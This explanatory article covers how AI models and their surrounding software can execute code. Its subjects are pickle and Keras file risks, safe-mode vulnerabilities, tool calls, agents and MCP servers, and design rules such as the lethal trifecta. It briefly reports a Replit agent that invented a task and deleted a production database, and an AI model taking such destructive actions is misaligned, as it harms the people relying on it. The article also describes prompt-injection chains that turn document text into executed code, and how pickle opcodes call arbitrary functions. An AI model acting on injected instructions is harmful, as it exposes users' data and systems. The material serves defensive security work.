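# AI models that execute code: security risks and how the ability is detected

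## What it means for a model to execute code

For security purposes, an AI model executes code when loading or using it makes a computer run instructions beyond the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. This can happen in two ways. Some model files contain program code that runs when someone opens or uses the file. Some language models (models that take in text and produce text) are part of an application that runs programs the model has written, or starts other software in response to the model's output. Both are useful to developers, but either can lead to arbitrary code execution, in which an attacker makes a computer run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Security researchers call this remote code execution when the attacker does it over a network.

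Strictly speaking, a model does not execute anything. Training produces weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, stored in arrays called tensors. Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, designed the Safetensors file format, for example, to hold only weights. According to the Safetensors documentation, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, the header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the tensor data follow. A program that reads such a file copies numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, can therefore promise in PyTorch's *Safetensors* that loading one "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine".

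A model's weights are numbers, and a program has to combine them with the input in the right order to produce an answer. That program comes from an installed library or arrives with the model. Another program has to act on the model's output if it is to do anything besides appear on a screen. Reiner (2024) says in *Anatomy of an LLM RCE* that a language model, which produces text, cannot be made to run code without adding conventional software outside it. Any model's ability to execute code therefore depends on what the software around it will load, interpret or carry out.

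### How Python code becomes something to save and run later

Much of that surrounding software is in Python, and Python has a convenient way of packing up code. The Python documentation uses this harmless function as an example:

```python
def myfunc(alist):
    return len(alist)
```

A Python function might take a list and return the number of items in it. Before running the function, Python translates its source text into bytecode, a series of small instructions for the Python interpreter. This function has five instructions: `RESUME` marks the start, `LOAD_GLOBAL` looks up the function named `len`, `LOAD_FAST` fetches the list, `CALL` applies `len` to the list, and `RETURN_VALUE` returns the result. According to Python's *Code objects*, a code object is the compiled form of a function body. It contains the instructions and associated data, such as constants and, for debugging tools, positions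 in the source text.

A program can write a code object to disk. Python does this routinely. When one file imports another, the interpreter stores the compiled version in a `.pyc` file so that it can skip the translation next time, as Real Python's *bytecode* describes. Python's `marshal` module does the writing and reading, and the bytes it produces can go into any file, including a model file. A program can later read the bytes back into a code object, even on someone else's machine that doesn't have the source text. It can then attach the code object to a new function and call that function, or pass the code object to Python's `exec` or `eval`, which run code directly. An early edition of the Python documentation's *Code Objects* describes the second method.

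A person who opens the model file in a text editor sees no readable program. `LOAD_GLOBAL` looks up whatever name the code object holds, so the same five instructions with another name in place of `len` could call a function that deletes a file. The Python maintainers warn on the documentation's *marshal* page against reading such data from any untrusted source. They also warn that code objects do not work across Python versions, which gives model authors a reason besides security to avoid them.

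After a code object is read back, a program must still take a separate step to run it. But reading Python objects saved in some other formats can itself call functions. One such format is pickle, which is built into Python and writes in-memory objects to a file.

### Three moments at which code can run

Suppose a small firm downloads a language model from a public site, serves it to its staff in a chat application, and adds a tool that runs Python for calculations. Code the firm did not write can run at three points in this system's life, and a different group of people is responsible for it at each point.

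| Moment | Who wrote the code | Who triggers it | Whose permissions it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the model file | Whoever made or last altered the model's files | The engineer or start-up script that loads the model | Those of the process that loads the model |
| Using the model on an input | The same people, or someone who crafted the input to exploit a bug | Whoever sends the input | Those of the process that serves the model |
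| Calling a tool | The tool's developer; with a Python tool, the model as well | The model's output, which depends on everything the model has read | Those of the program that runs the tool |

To load the model, the firm's engineer runs a short script that downloads it and prepares it for use. The installed library already contains the code for standard designs, but newer designs are often not standard. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, explain that an author who invents, say, a new way of encoding word positions has to publish Python code along with the weights, since every user would otherwise have to rebuild the design by hand. If the engineer turns on the loading option that allows custom code, the author's Python files run with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine, so on the engineer's laptop they can read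 whatever the engineer can read.

The code a user downloads may not have been written by the model's named author. Siddiq and colleagues' threat model includes attackers who take over a respected maintainer's account, or who alter the files in transit or in a local cache. Hosting sites also cannot realistically read everything first, since Hugging Face alone had around 2.1 million models in January 2026.

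**Using the model.** An employee now types a question. A standard language model only does arithmetic in response, but some formats store the computation as well as the weights. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library from Google, represents a model as a graph of operations. In an older version of their security policy, TensorFlow's maintainers noted that a running graph may read and write files, use the network and start further processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes an attack built on such capabilities, in which the harmful behaviour appears when somebody runs the model. Model authors can also add their own operators. The security company Palo Alto Networks explains in *PAIT TF 300* that its scanner flags TensorFlow models containing an unknown operator that will execute code at inference, when the trained model is used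 on an input. If the firm had picked such a model, an employee who has never seen the model file would set off the code, and it might run again with every message.

An attacker can run code through a malicious input even if the model is harmless. TensorFlow's current policy gives the example of a video that exploits a flaw in the video-handling code to run the attacker's instructions. The maintainers consider eight input formats, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV, safe to accept from untrusted sources, and want users to isolate the processing of all others.

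A model can execute code by calling a tool. Suppose an employee uploads a spreadsheet to a firm's chat application and asks for the average of a column. The model writes a few lines of Python, the application runs them, and the model uses the result to write its answer. A tool that runs program text in this way is called a code interpreter. Because the model writes the program in response to the request, inspecting the model's files beforehand could not have found it. The program's access depends on how the firm built the tool. If the application runs the program inside its own server process, the program has the server's permissions, possibly including its database passwords. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes a more careful arrangement in OpenAI's ChatGPT. When a conversation needed Python, ChatGPT started a separate container (an isolated environment with its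 own file system), and a small web server inside the container passed the code in and the results out.

### Tool calls, agents, plugins and MCP servers

A tool is a function outside the model that the surrounding software runs when the model requests it, and a tool call is that request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs its own code with the arguments from the call; it sends the output to the model; and the model writes a reply or makes further calls. For a question about the weather in Paris, the call might consist of the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris". The model's only information about the tool is the description in its input. Reiner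 traced this process in the source code of LoLLMs, an open-source chat program, and found ordinary Python that searches the model's text for a block in the agreed format, extracts a function name and arguments, looks the name up in a table and calls the function.

Tools run in different places, with different permissions. Anthropic's customers run most tools on their own machines, including the shell tool, for which Anthropic supplies only the request format. Anthropic runs web search and its code execution tool on its own servers. Two applications that look identical to a user may therefore expose quite different computers to the model.

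An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding on the next step. Anthropic describes the loop as a few lines of ordinary code that run tools and return the results for as long as the model's responses contain tool calls. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer, declines to continue or reaches a length limit. The important change for security is that one request from a person may lead to many tool calls, each of which depends on results the person has not seen.

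A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, instructions or programs to an AI application. A calendar plugin, for example, might add a tool for reading appointments and instructions on when to use it. The person who installs a plugin expands what the model can request, usually without reading the plugin's code or instructions.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a developer write a tool once for many applications. According to the protocol's documentation, the application, or host, creates a client for each server, which may be a remote service or a program on the same machine. Connecting a local server runs its developer's code before any tool is called, because the protocol's local connection method has the client start the server as a new process on the user's computer. That process may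 run with the same privileges as the client, according to the protocol's security pages. The protocol is widely used. When the project released a new version of the standard in July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or the developer's. It is possible because a language model receives everything as one body of input, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, the contents of a spreadsheet, and the result of the last tool call. An attacker who can write in any of these places can try to steer the model. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a document or web page rather than from the person typing. In the example, a stranger who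 emailed the spreadsheet to the firm could have put a sentence in one of its cells that might change the Python the model writes. The employee would then have triggered code that the stranger had in effect written. Park reported that a single indirect injection could affect the rest of a ChatGPT session, including by tampering with other documents that the user uploaded.

### Ability, vulnerability and malicious code

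People tend to use "this model can execute code" to describe three different findings. The first is an intended ability to run code, which the developers built and usually documented. The second is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make the system run code that its developers meant to rule out. The third is malicious code, which its author wrote to do harm. Malicious code may not need a vulnerability, since a system that is intended to run code can run malicious code too.

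The calculator in LoLLMs shows how a reasonable feature can create a vulnerability without anyone acting maliciously. Its developers wanted the model to do sums, so they gave it a tool that evaluated expressions in Python, with restrictions meant to leave only mathematical functions available. Reiner got past the restrictions with an ordinary chat message and made the server run other commands. The developers have fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2024-6982 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

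Software developers and security researchers often agree on what a program does but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Keras, a Python library for building models, let authors save small pieces of Python inside a model as a Lambda layer, and versions before 2.13 loaded such models without restriction. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that Google considered the documentation sufficient and did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. The centre issued a CVE identifier anyway, to give users a reason to upgrade. It argued that someone who loads a model with a trusted library may well assume that only the library's code will run, and only to compute a prediction. Google had a point too, since TensorFlow's policy tells readers that using an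 untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. PyTorch's *Security Policy* takes the same position, and its maintainers do not count harm from running an untrusted model as a flaw in PyTorch. A very similar dispute arose over local MCP servers in April 2026. According to *MCP STDIO Command Injection*, a page by the security vendor PolicyLayer, the firm Ox Security published the way clients launch these servers as a security issue, and Anthropic replied that it was expected behaviour.

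In the Keras dispute, those who favor a CVE seem to have the stronger practical argument, because a warning in a policy document protects only people who read it. But if the maintainers regard running code as a feature, vulnerability lists may contain no CVE for it, and a fully updated system can still run a stranger's program.

Ability, vulnerability and malice also require different evidence. Establishing an ability means examining file formats, loading options and lists of tools, while establishing a vulnerability means showing that some restriction fails. Malice is harder to establish because the same operation can serve an honest purpose in one model and theft in another, and because, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, careless authors also publish unsafe code without meaning harm. When Palo Alto Networks' scanner flags an unknown operator, it has found an ability, but the operator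 may be benign. TensorFlow's maintainers write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, so they advise users who share models to isolate them.

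## Why running code enlarges the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can supply input to it or cause it to act. Giving a language model a code interpreter barely changes the input side, since the same emails, documents and web pages reach the model as before. It greatly changes what the system can do in response. The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker can influence what the model writes by placing text in something the model reads.
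2. If every tool is a fixed function, the model can only cause calls to those functions, and a reviewer who reads their code can work out the worst that each could do.
3. If one tool is an interpreter, the model can cause any program to run that the environment permits.
4. The reviewer can then limit the harm only by limiting the environment, meaning the files, network connections, credentials and computing time within the program's reach.

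There is good evidence for the first step, that malicious prompts can get past defences. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The other steps concern what an attacker gains by succeeding.

### Fixed functions and arbitrary programs

Suppose a spreadsheet assistant has three functions. `read_range` returns the contents of a block of cells, `column_average` returns the mean of a column, and `write_cell` puts a number or plain text into one cell. More generally, if an application has n functions, f₁ to fₙ, and each fᵢ accepts arguments from a set Aᵢ, then the model has |A₁| + … + |Aₙ| possible actions at each step, one for each pair of a function and an argument it accepts.

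A sheet with 1,000 rows and 10 columns contains 27,527,500 rectangular blocks, so `read_range` alone has over 27 million possible calls. The reviewer can still tell how much harm the function could do without checking each call, because a few lines of code show that every call returns cells from the open workbook and does nothing else.

Velida, in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*, describes a real application of this kind, a chat assistant for Velida's own health data. Its twelve functions only read data. Functions that expect a date reject anything else, those that take a date range reject spans of more than 365 days, and those that return lists of records return at most 50 per page. The list of functions is part of the source code, so the model cannot add to it.

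Reviewing a fixed list of functions one at a time can still miss risks. A function that reads private files and another that sends email may each be acceptable alone but dangerous together, so Microsoft's Defender security product assesses an agent's combination of tools. Velida also noticed that the health assistant's sessions share a cache, which could expose one person's data to another in an application with several users. But a reviewer with a fixed list at least knows which functions and shared data to examine.

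Suppose a code interpreter, `run_python`, replaces the three functions. Its code may also be only a few lines long, but the reviewer can learn from it only that it will run whatever program it receives. That program can open files, start other programs and connect to other computers, and a loop inside it can do in one call what would otherwise take thousands. With the same permissions, a Python program can do everything the three functions could do and much more.

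A tool can be an interpreter even if its name doesn't suggest it. The calculator in LoLLMs evaluated its argument as Python, though it looked like a fixed function. A tool that accepts shell commands or free-form database queries has the same problem. `write_cell` would have it too if it accepted formulas, because a formula is a small program that the spreadsheet application runs.

### What one cell can do

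Suppose the workbook holds survey responses, and a stranger wrote one of the comments. An employee uploads the workbook and asks for the average of a column. In the worst case, the model follows any instructions in the stranger's comment.

With the three fixed functions, the attacker can make the assistant read other cells, report a false average, overwrite figures and put a misleading message in its answer. This may be serious if the firm bases decisions on the figures. The attacker cannot reach the database password stored on the same server, because none of the functions reads it, but may still be able to get the workbook's contents out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) points out that an image loaded from the web or a link the user clicks can carry data to an attacker, so the firm also has to control what the chat window displays.

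With Python, the answer depends on the environment:

| What the environment provides | Attacker's reach with three fixed functions | Attacker's reach with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Network access and stored credentials | Read and alter the open workbook; mislead the user | Copy out any readable file; read, change or delete whatever the credentials open; download more software; try other machines on the firm's network |
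| Network access but no credentials | The same | Copy out the workbook and any other readable file; download more software; try machines that require no password |
| Neither | The same | Alter any writable file, including later uploads; use up computing time; try to escape from the sandbox |

The middle column stays the same because the fixed functions use neither the network nor the credentials. In the right-hand column, the attacker can do less each time the firm removes something from the environment.

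An attacker can still do some harm under the conditions in the bottom row. In the tampering that Park described, a program left running in ChatGPT's sandbox could replace the links in a user's Word and Excel files with links to phishing sites. The user might then email the files to colleagues or post them on a wiki, which would spread the attack beyond the sandbox even if the sandbox had no network connection. Park noted that a session could last several hours. `write_cell` could also plant a bad link, but only in the open workbook and one cell at a time. The interpreter therefore adds modestly to what the attacker could already do when the environment is empty and offline. Most of the extra danger comes from the network access and credentials that developers leave available to it.

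### From a cell's text to a program

If a column of numbers contains a sentence, a language model may follow it as an instruction, because the model receives data and instructions together. An ordinary spreadsheet program will skip the sentence or report an error.

Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from, say, a web form as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has an equally reliable defence against prompt injection in language models.

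An interpreter adds another conversion. The model may first take the cell's text as an instruction, and the application then runs the model's text as a program. This makes the attacker's job easier, because they can describe a goal in plain English instead of supplying working code that fits the target, as traditional code injection usually requires. The model can write the program, look up file names, and often correct the program if it fails. Velida notes that a program written on the spot can also bypass traditional security controls.

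Vendors sell filters that try to catch malicious text before the model acts on it. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. For 100 attempts it is over 99%. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better. After one missed attempt, an attacker can misuse a workbook through the fixed-function assistant, but everything in the environment through the Python assistant.

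### The lethal trifecta

Developers cannot list every program a model might write or rely on filters, so several people have proposed rules about which abilities an agent may combine. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. He advises users never to give an agent all three, because an attacker's text could then make the agent fetch private data and send it out.

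The spreadsheet assistant with Python and network access has all three if the workbook is confidential. Cutting off the network removes one of them, the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has only fixed functions, a developer can check for this ability by reading the list of tools. An agent with an interpreter has it whenever the environment allows outbound connections, even if nobody has built a tool for sending anything.

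Willison has acknowledged that the trifecta is too lax in one respect, because it covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete the company's records passes the test if it cannot send anything out. The rule is also too strict for many products that people want. An assistant that reads a person's inbox and sends replies has all three abilities by design, and few companies will follow advice not to build one.

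### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is an attempt to cover more than theft. An agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta modeled its rule partly on *The Rule Of 2* from Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. That rule concerns code that combines untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

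One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that writes and runs code across a company's own infrastructure. Because it can access and change production systems, its developers must keep untrustworthy data away from it, which they do by filtering what it reads by author. Another is a research assistant that browses the open web from a restrictive sandbox, without the user's logged-in accounts. An agent's permissions may also change during a session. It could start by searching the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access after permanently losing its ability to communicate.

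Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent combining untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to such systems could change things only in places such as a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it leaves the developer with the difficult task of deciding which systems matter.

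The rule can also be too strict if applied literally. If the spreadsheet contains salaries and a comment from a stranger, the assistant handles both private data and untrustworthy input, and even the harmless-looking `write_cell` changes state. An employee would then have to approve every edit, even if the assistant were working offline on a disposable copy. Exempting scratch files that nobody else will use would be reasonable, but it's unclear from Meta's wording whether the rule allows this.

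There are gaps in the other direction too:

- **Mistakes.** The rule permits the internal coding agent, which can damage production systems without any attacker. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, cites an agent from the coding company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule does not address.
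- **Memory.** The rule applies within a session, but some agents keep notes between sessions. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and affected its behaviour weeks later. A session can therefore contain an attacker's text even if the agent reads nothing untrustworthy that day.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the stricter rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with negative side effects. For the spreadsheet assistant, this means that after the model has read the stranger's comment, its Python must run somewhere it can do no damage. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents with deliberately limited tasks.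 This rule seems the safest of those for an interpreter, but it excludes much of what people buy general-purpose agents for.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* reports that coding agents in 2026 run shell commands, install packages and use the network, and that many developers let them do so automatically with the developer's full permissions. An agent set up this way that reads a stranger's web page or package has all three of Meta's properties and no one supervising it. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for some sought-after uses, such as background processes that would have to stop and wait for a person.

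### OWASP's entry on unexpected code execution

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP (2025) released a top ten for applications built around agents, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. The fifth entry, ASI05, is "Unexpected Code Execution". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, summarises it as unsafe code generation, deserialization (rebuilding a saved object, which can run code) or shell execution triggered by crafted prompts or poisoned inputs.

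ASI05 lists precautions and has no rule about combinations. Under the guidelines Velida quotes, developers should ban Python's `eval` in production agents and never run agents' code as root, the account with full control of a machine. They should run the code in sandboxed containers with strict limits, including on network access, and give each session its own environment. They should also check generated code before it runs and require human approval for runs with elevated permissions.

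The guideline bans `eval` but also calls for "safe interpreters", so a sensible reading is that developers must not evaluate the model's text inside the application's own process, as the LoLLMs developers did with their calculator. Taken literally, the ban would rule out a Python assistant altogether, because the assistant's job is to evaluate program text.

The entry can also be too lax because, in Velida's account, it focuses on execution that leads to a compromised host or container, lasting access or an escape from the sandbox. A program that stays inside its container and sends out a customer list over a permitted connection does none of these things. OWASP's list covers the misuse of legitimate tools in a separate entry, so a developer who uses ASI05 as the whole checklist would miss an important case. Unlike the trifecta and the Rule of Two, the entry also gives no threshold at which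 a design becomes unacceptable.

### Is an interpreter always worse than a fixed tool?

Python in an empty, offline sandbox can be much safer than a single fixed function with broad credentials. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which had all three parts of the trifecta without a code interpreter. It could read public issues that anyone might have written, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

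In a more recent case, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to start any of the nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Even this short list of tasks could expose private data because the tasks had access to the user's accounts. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) notes that "excessive agency", which includes giving a model more ability to act than is safe, has risen to third in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications.

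These cases show that an interpreter is not always more dangerous than a fixed tool. They don't affect the four-step argument, which compares two assistants with the same permissions. If the permissions differ, either assistant could be more dangerous, so developers should probably decide what an agent can access before they worry about whether it uses Python.

An interpreter often starts with more access than it needs, because the easiest way to add one is to run the model's code in the existing server process, with all of the server's permissions. A separate environment takes extra work to build and may have flaws of its own. Sotiropoulos cites an incident in which code run by the agent Auto-GPT escaped from its container.

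### Can a model without tools do the same harm?

A model that only produces text can still cause harm through people who act on that text. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an assistant that an attacker has given false information. It tells a finance employee that a supplier's payment has passed its checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. Similarly, when a programmer copies a command from a chat window into a terminal, the command runs with the programmer's permissions.

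A model without tools can still cause harm, but a person has to act on its output, and that person may hesitate, ask a colleague or notice that the supplier's name is wrong. An interpreter runs the model's code within seconds, without this scrutiny. An attacker who relies on people also has to persuade each one, whereas a single poisoned document could affect every agent that opens it.

This protection depends on how carefully the person checks. A developer who accepts every command unread provides almost none, and Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning blindly. The Rule of Two has the same weakness, because it relies on human approval whenever an agent has all three properties. If the spreadsheet assistant shows employees forty lines of Python and an "Allow" button, most will have no basis for a decision. They would be more likely to decide well if the screen listed the files the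 program could change and the addresses it could contact, provided the sandbox enforced that list.

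## Code stored inside model files

In some model file formats, stored code runs while a program is still reading the file. A person may therefore have no chance to refuse before the code runs, unlike when an agent asks for approval first.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) divides model formats into two groups. Code-based formats, mainly pickle, store Python objects in a form that Python executes to rebuild them. Data-based formats describe the model in a fixed notation such as JSON, a common text format for structured data. Data-based files can also lead to arbitrary code execution, as past cases with Keras's current format show.

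### Pickle as a small machine

A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, for a simple virtual machine inside Python. According to the comments in Python's `pickletools` module, the machine has a stack, where it adds and removes objects at the top, and a memo, where it can keep objects for reuse. It goes through the opcodes once, from first to last. Most opcodes put a simple value on the stack or combine values already there. At the `STOP` opcode, the machine returns the object on top of the stack.

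Pickle has opcodes for numbers, text and lists, but not for the thousands of object types that libraries define, such as tensors and network layers. A type can therefore supply a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments that recreate the object. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle*, the file stores the function's name and module but none of its code. Pickle finds the function on the user's computer when it loads the file.

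Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, sort the opcodes that matter for security into three groups:

- **Import.** `GLOBAL` reads the names of a module and an object from the file, imports the object and puts it on the stack. `STACK_GLOBAL` does the same with names that are already on the stack.
- **Invoke.** `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. `NEWOBJ` creates an object from a class. `BUILD` restores an object's saved state, and can call the object's own method to do so.
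- **Alter.** `APPEND` and `SETITEM` add entries to lists and dictionaries.

### A file that makes a date

The following harmless pickle program creates the date 3 July 2026. The right-hand column lists the stack after each step, with the top item last.

| Opcode | What it does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` with `datetime` and `date` | Imports Python's date constructor | `date` |
| `MARK` | Marks where the arguments begin | `date`, mark |
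| `INT` 2026 | Adds the year | `date`, mark, 2026 |
| `INT` 7 | Adds the month | `date`, mark, 2026, 7 |
| `INT` 3 | Adds the day | `date`, mark, 2026, 7, 3 |
| `TUPLE` | Groups everything after the mark | `date`, (2026, 7, 3) |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `date` with the three arguments | 3 July 2026 |
| `STOP` | Returns the top object | Empty |

Python packs the year, month and day into four bytes when it saves a date, but it follows the same pattern of importing a function, supplying arguments and calling it.

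Only the first row is specific to dates. `REDUCE` calls whatever function is on the stack, and the two names after `GLOBAL` are ordinary text. By default, Python will import any class or function that a pickle file names, and the standard library includes functions that delete files, start other programs, or run text as Python code. An attacker who writes the opcodes directly can name any of these, because the machine cannot detect whether a real `__reduce__` method produced the file.

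The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own, but this hardly limits an attacker, because a single call can start a program written in a language that has all of them.

When loading a pickle, Python used to check whether a function was marked as safe before calling it. Those checks were removed in Python 2.3. According to comments in Android's copy of the source code, the developers had abandoned "any pretense" that pickles from untrusted parties might be safe to load, because nobody had done enough analysis to guarantee it. The documentation now includes a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

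An engineer cannot safely load the file and then inspect the resulting object, because any calls in the file run during loading. Loading returns only the object on top of the stack at the end, so a file can make other calls along the way and still deliver a good model. Good answers from the model are therefore no evidence that its file was harmless. The alter group adds another risk. Qin and colleagues point out that a pickle can modify objects in the running Python program that were never part of the model.

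Developers can restrict the pickle virtual machine by replacing its name lookup with one that checks an allowlist. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, so it refuses to load some harmless models. Engineers can use `pickletools` to list the opcodes without running them.

### The Keras Lambda layer

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive. Inside it, a text file named `config.json` lists the model's layers and their settings. A standard layer needs only its type and a few numbers, because the installed library already has the code. A Lambda layer lets an author use a Python expression of their own as a layer, and Keras' *Lambda layer* page gives an example that squares its input:

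```python
model.add(Lambda(lambda x: x ** 2))
```

The library has no copy of this expression, so the saved model has to include it. Keras does so with a code object:

1. On saving, Keras takes the function's code object and uses `marshal` to turn it into bytes.
2. It writes the bytes in base64, an encoding that uses only ordinary characters, because JSON can hold only text.
3. It places this text in the layer's entry in `config.json`.
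4. On loading, Keras decodes the text into bytes, `marshal` rebuilds the code object, and Keras attaches it to a new function. Corgea, a security company, describes this step in its analysis of a Keras flaw.
5. Keras calls the function.

JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* warns that code embedded in a Lambda layer will run when somebody loads the model, before the model processes any input. The same function also runs each time the model processes an input, because the layer computes part of the model's answer.

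A Lambda layer contains the instructions it runs, whereas the date file, a pickle file, contains only the name of a function and works only if that function exists on the user's machine. Both give an attacker a great deal of freedom, but a reviewer can read the function's name in a pickle file, while the Lambda layer's instructions appear in `config.json` as a long string of unreadable characters.

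The Keras documentation calls the bytecode stored for Lambda layers "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe" and recommends defining a layer class instead. The file then contains only the layer's settings, and the user has to obtain the class's code separately. This is more work for both the model's author and its user, which is presumably why Lambda layers remain popular for quick experiments.

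### Safe mode and how it failed

Keras 2.13 introduced `safe_mode`, an option that makes the `load_model` function stop with an error if a file contains a Lambda layer's code. It is on by default. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.models.load_model* defines the option narrowly, as disallowing "unsafe lambda deserialization", and applies it only to the newest file format, version 3.

The CERT Coordination Center noted in 2024 that Keras did not perform its safe-mode check on models saved in older formats, a limit users could easily miss. According to *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv*, an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for legacy `.h5` files even when a user set it explicitly. The maintainers had documented the restriction, but a user who turns on safe mode may reasonably expect either protection or an error.

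Keras's developers had assumed that stored Lambda code was the dangerous part of a model in the new format and that the rest of the configuration only described the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported in March that the configuration could also name arbitrary Python modules and functions, which Keras would then call with arguments from the file. Reading JSON is safe in itself, but Keras recreated the pickle problem by calling the functions that the JSON named.

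Keras's maintainers responded by restricting model files to functions from Keras and a few related packages. Andrey Polkovnichenko of JFrog found that Keras's own functions could still be harmful when given certain arguments, and OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) reported in August that a malicious model could still overwrite files on the user's machine. Overwriting the right file can often let an attacker run arbitrary code. Keras 3.11.0 fixed the flaw.

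INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes another vulnerability fixed in the same release. A model file could switch off safe mode, the setting meant to restrict it, while Keras was loading the file.

In April 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reported that Keras's safe mode did not cover models loaded through `TFSMLayer`, a type of layer that loads a second model, in TensorFlow's own format, from outside the `.keras` file. Keras applied safe mode to the first model but loaded the second without checking it. The attacker's code would run when somebody used the model, so a successful load in safe mode would not have shown that the model was safe. According to the release notes in *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, Keras now blocks such layers from loading in safe mode.

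INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026), published on 3 July, describes a flaw in how Keras handled its `safe_mode` setting, which can be on, off or unset. `load_model` turns it on, but other Keras functions that rebuild or copy individual layers leave it unset. Keras's developers had assumed that the `safe_mode` check would refuse Lambda code unless someone had explicitly allowed it. The check instead treated "unset" as "off", so a program could run a stranger's Lambda code even though its developer had never disabled any protection.

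INCIBE lists only version 3.14.0 as vulnerable, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists every version before 3.12.3 and all versions from 3.13.0 up to the fix in 3.15.0. A firm running 3.13.2 that consulted only INCIBE's entry might have concluded that it didn't need to act.

Sixteen days later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) reported nearly the same mistake in version 3.15.0, the release with the fix. The mistake involved `TorchModuleWrapper`, a layer that contains a PyTorch model stored as pickle data. Keras would unpickle that data without restrictions outside `load_model` unless the developer had turned safe mode on.

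Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that each allowed arbitrary code execution in loading methods that developers promote as secure. They conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading, and the Keras advisories seem to support this. A loader that has to restore any model an author might design must look up types and functions by name, so its developers have to anticipate what every one of them could do.

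Safe mode still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw that the user hasn't yet patched instead of a documented feature that works in every version. But the name "safe mode" may itself cause some harm. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security-oriented wording led them to trust such settings more than the evidence warrants.

Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for models from the scikit-learn library, instead lists any types in the file that it does not trust by default and refuses to load the model until the user approves them. This relies less on the developers' foresight and more on the user's judgment, but many users will not know whether an unfamiliar type is dangerous.

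### Other formats that contain programs

The main formats differ in whether their code can run, and so cause harm, as soon as an engineer opens the file or only when somebody sends the model an input.

| Format | What a file can contain besides weights | When code can run |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Names of functions to call, with arguments | On loading |
| Keras with a Lambda layer | Compiled Python | On loading and on use |
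| TorchScript | Code files and pickle files | On loading and on use |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations | On use |
| ONNX | A graph of operators, some of which may be custom | On use; a custom operator's library may also run code when the application loads it |
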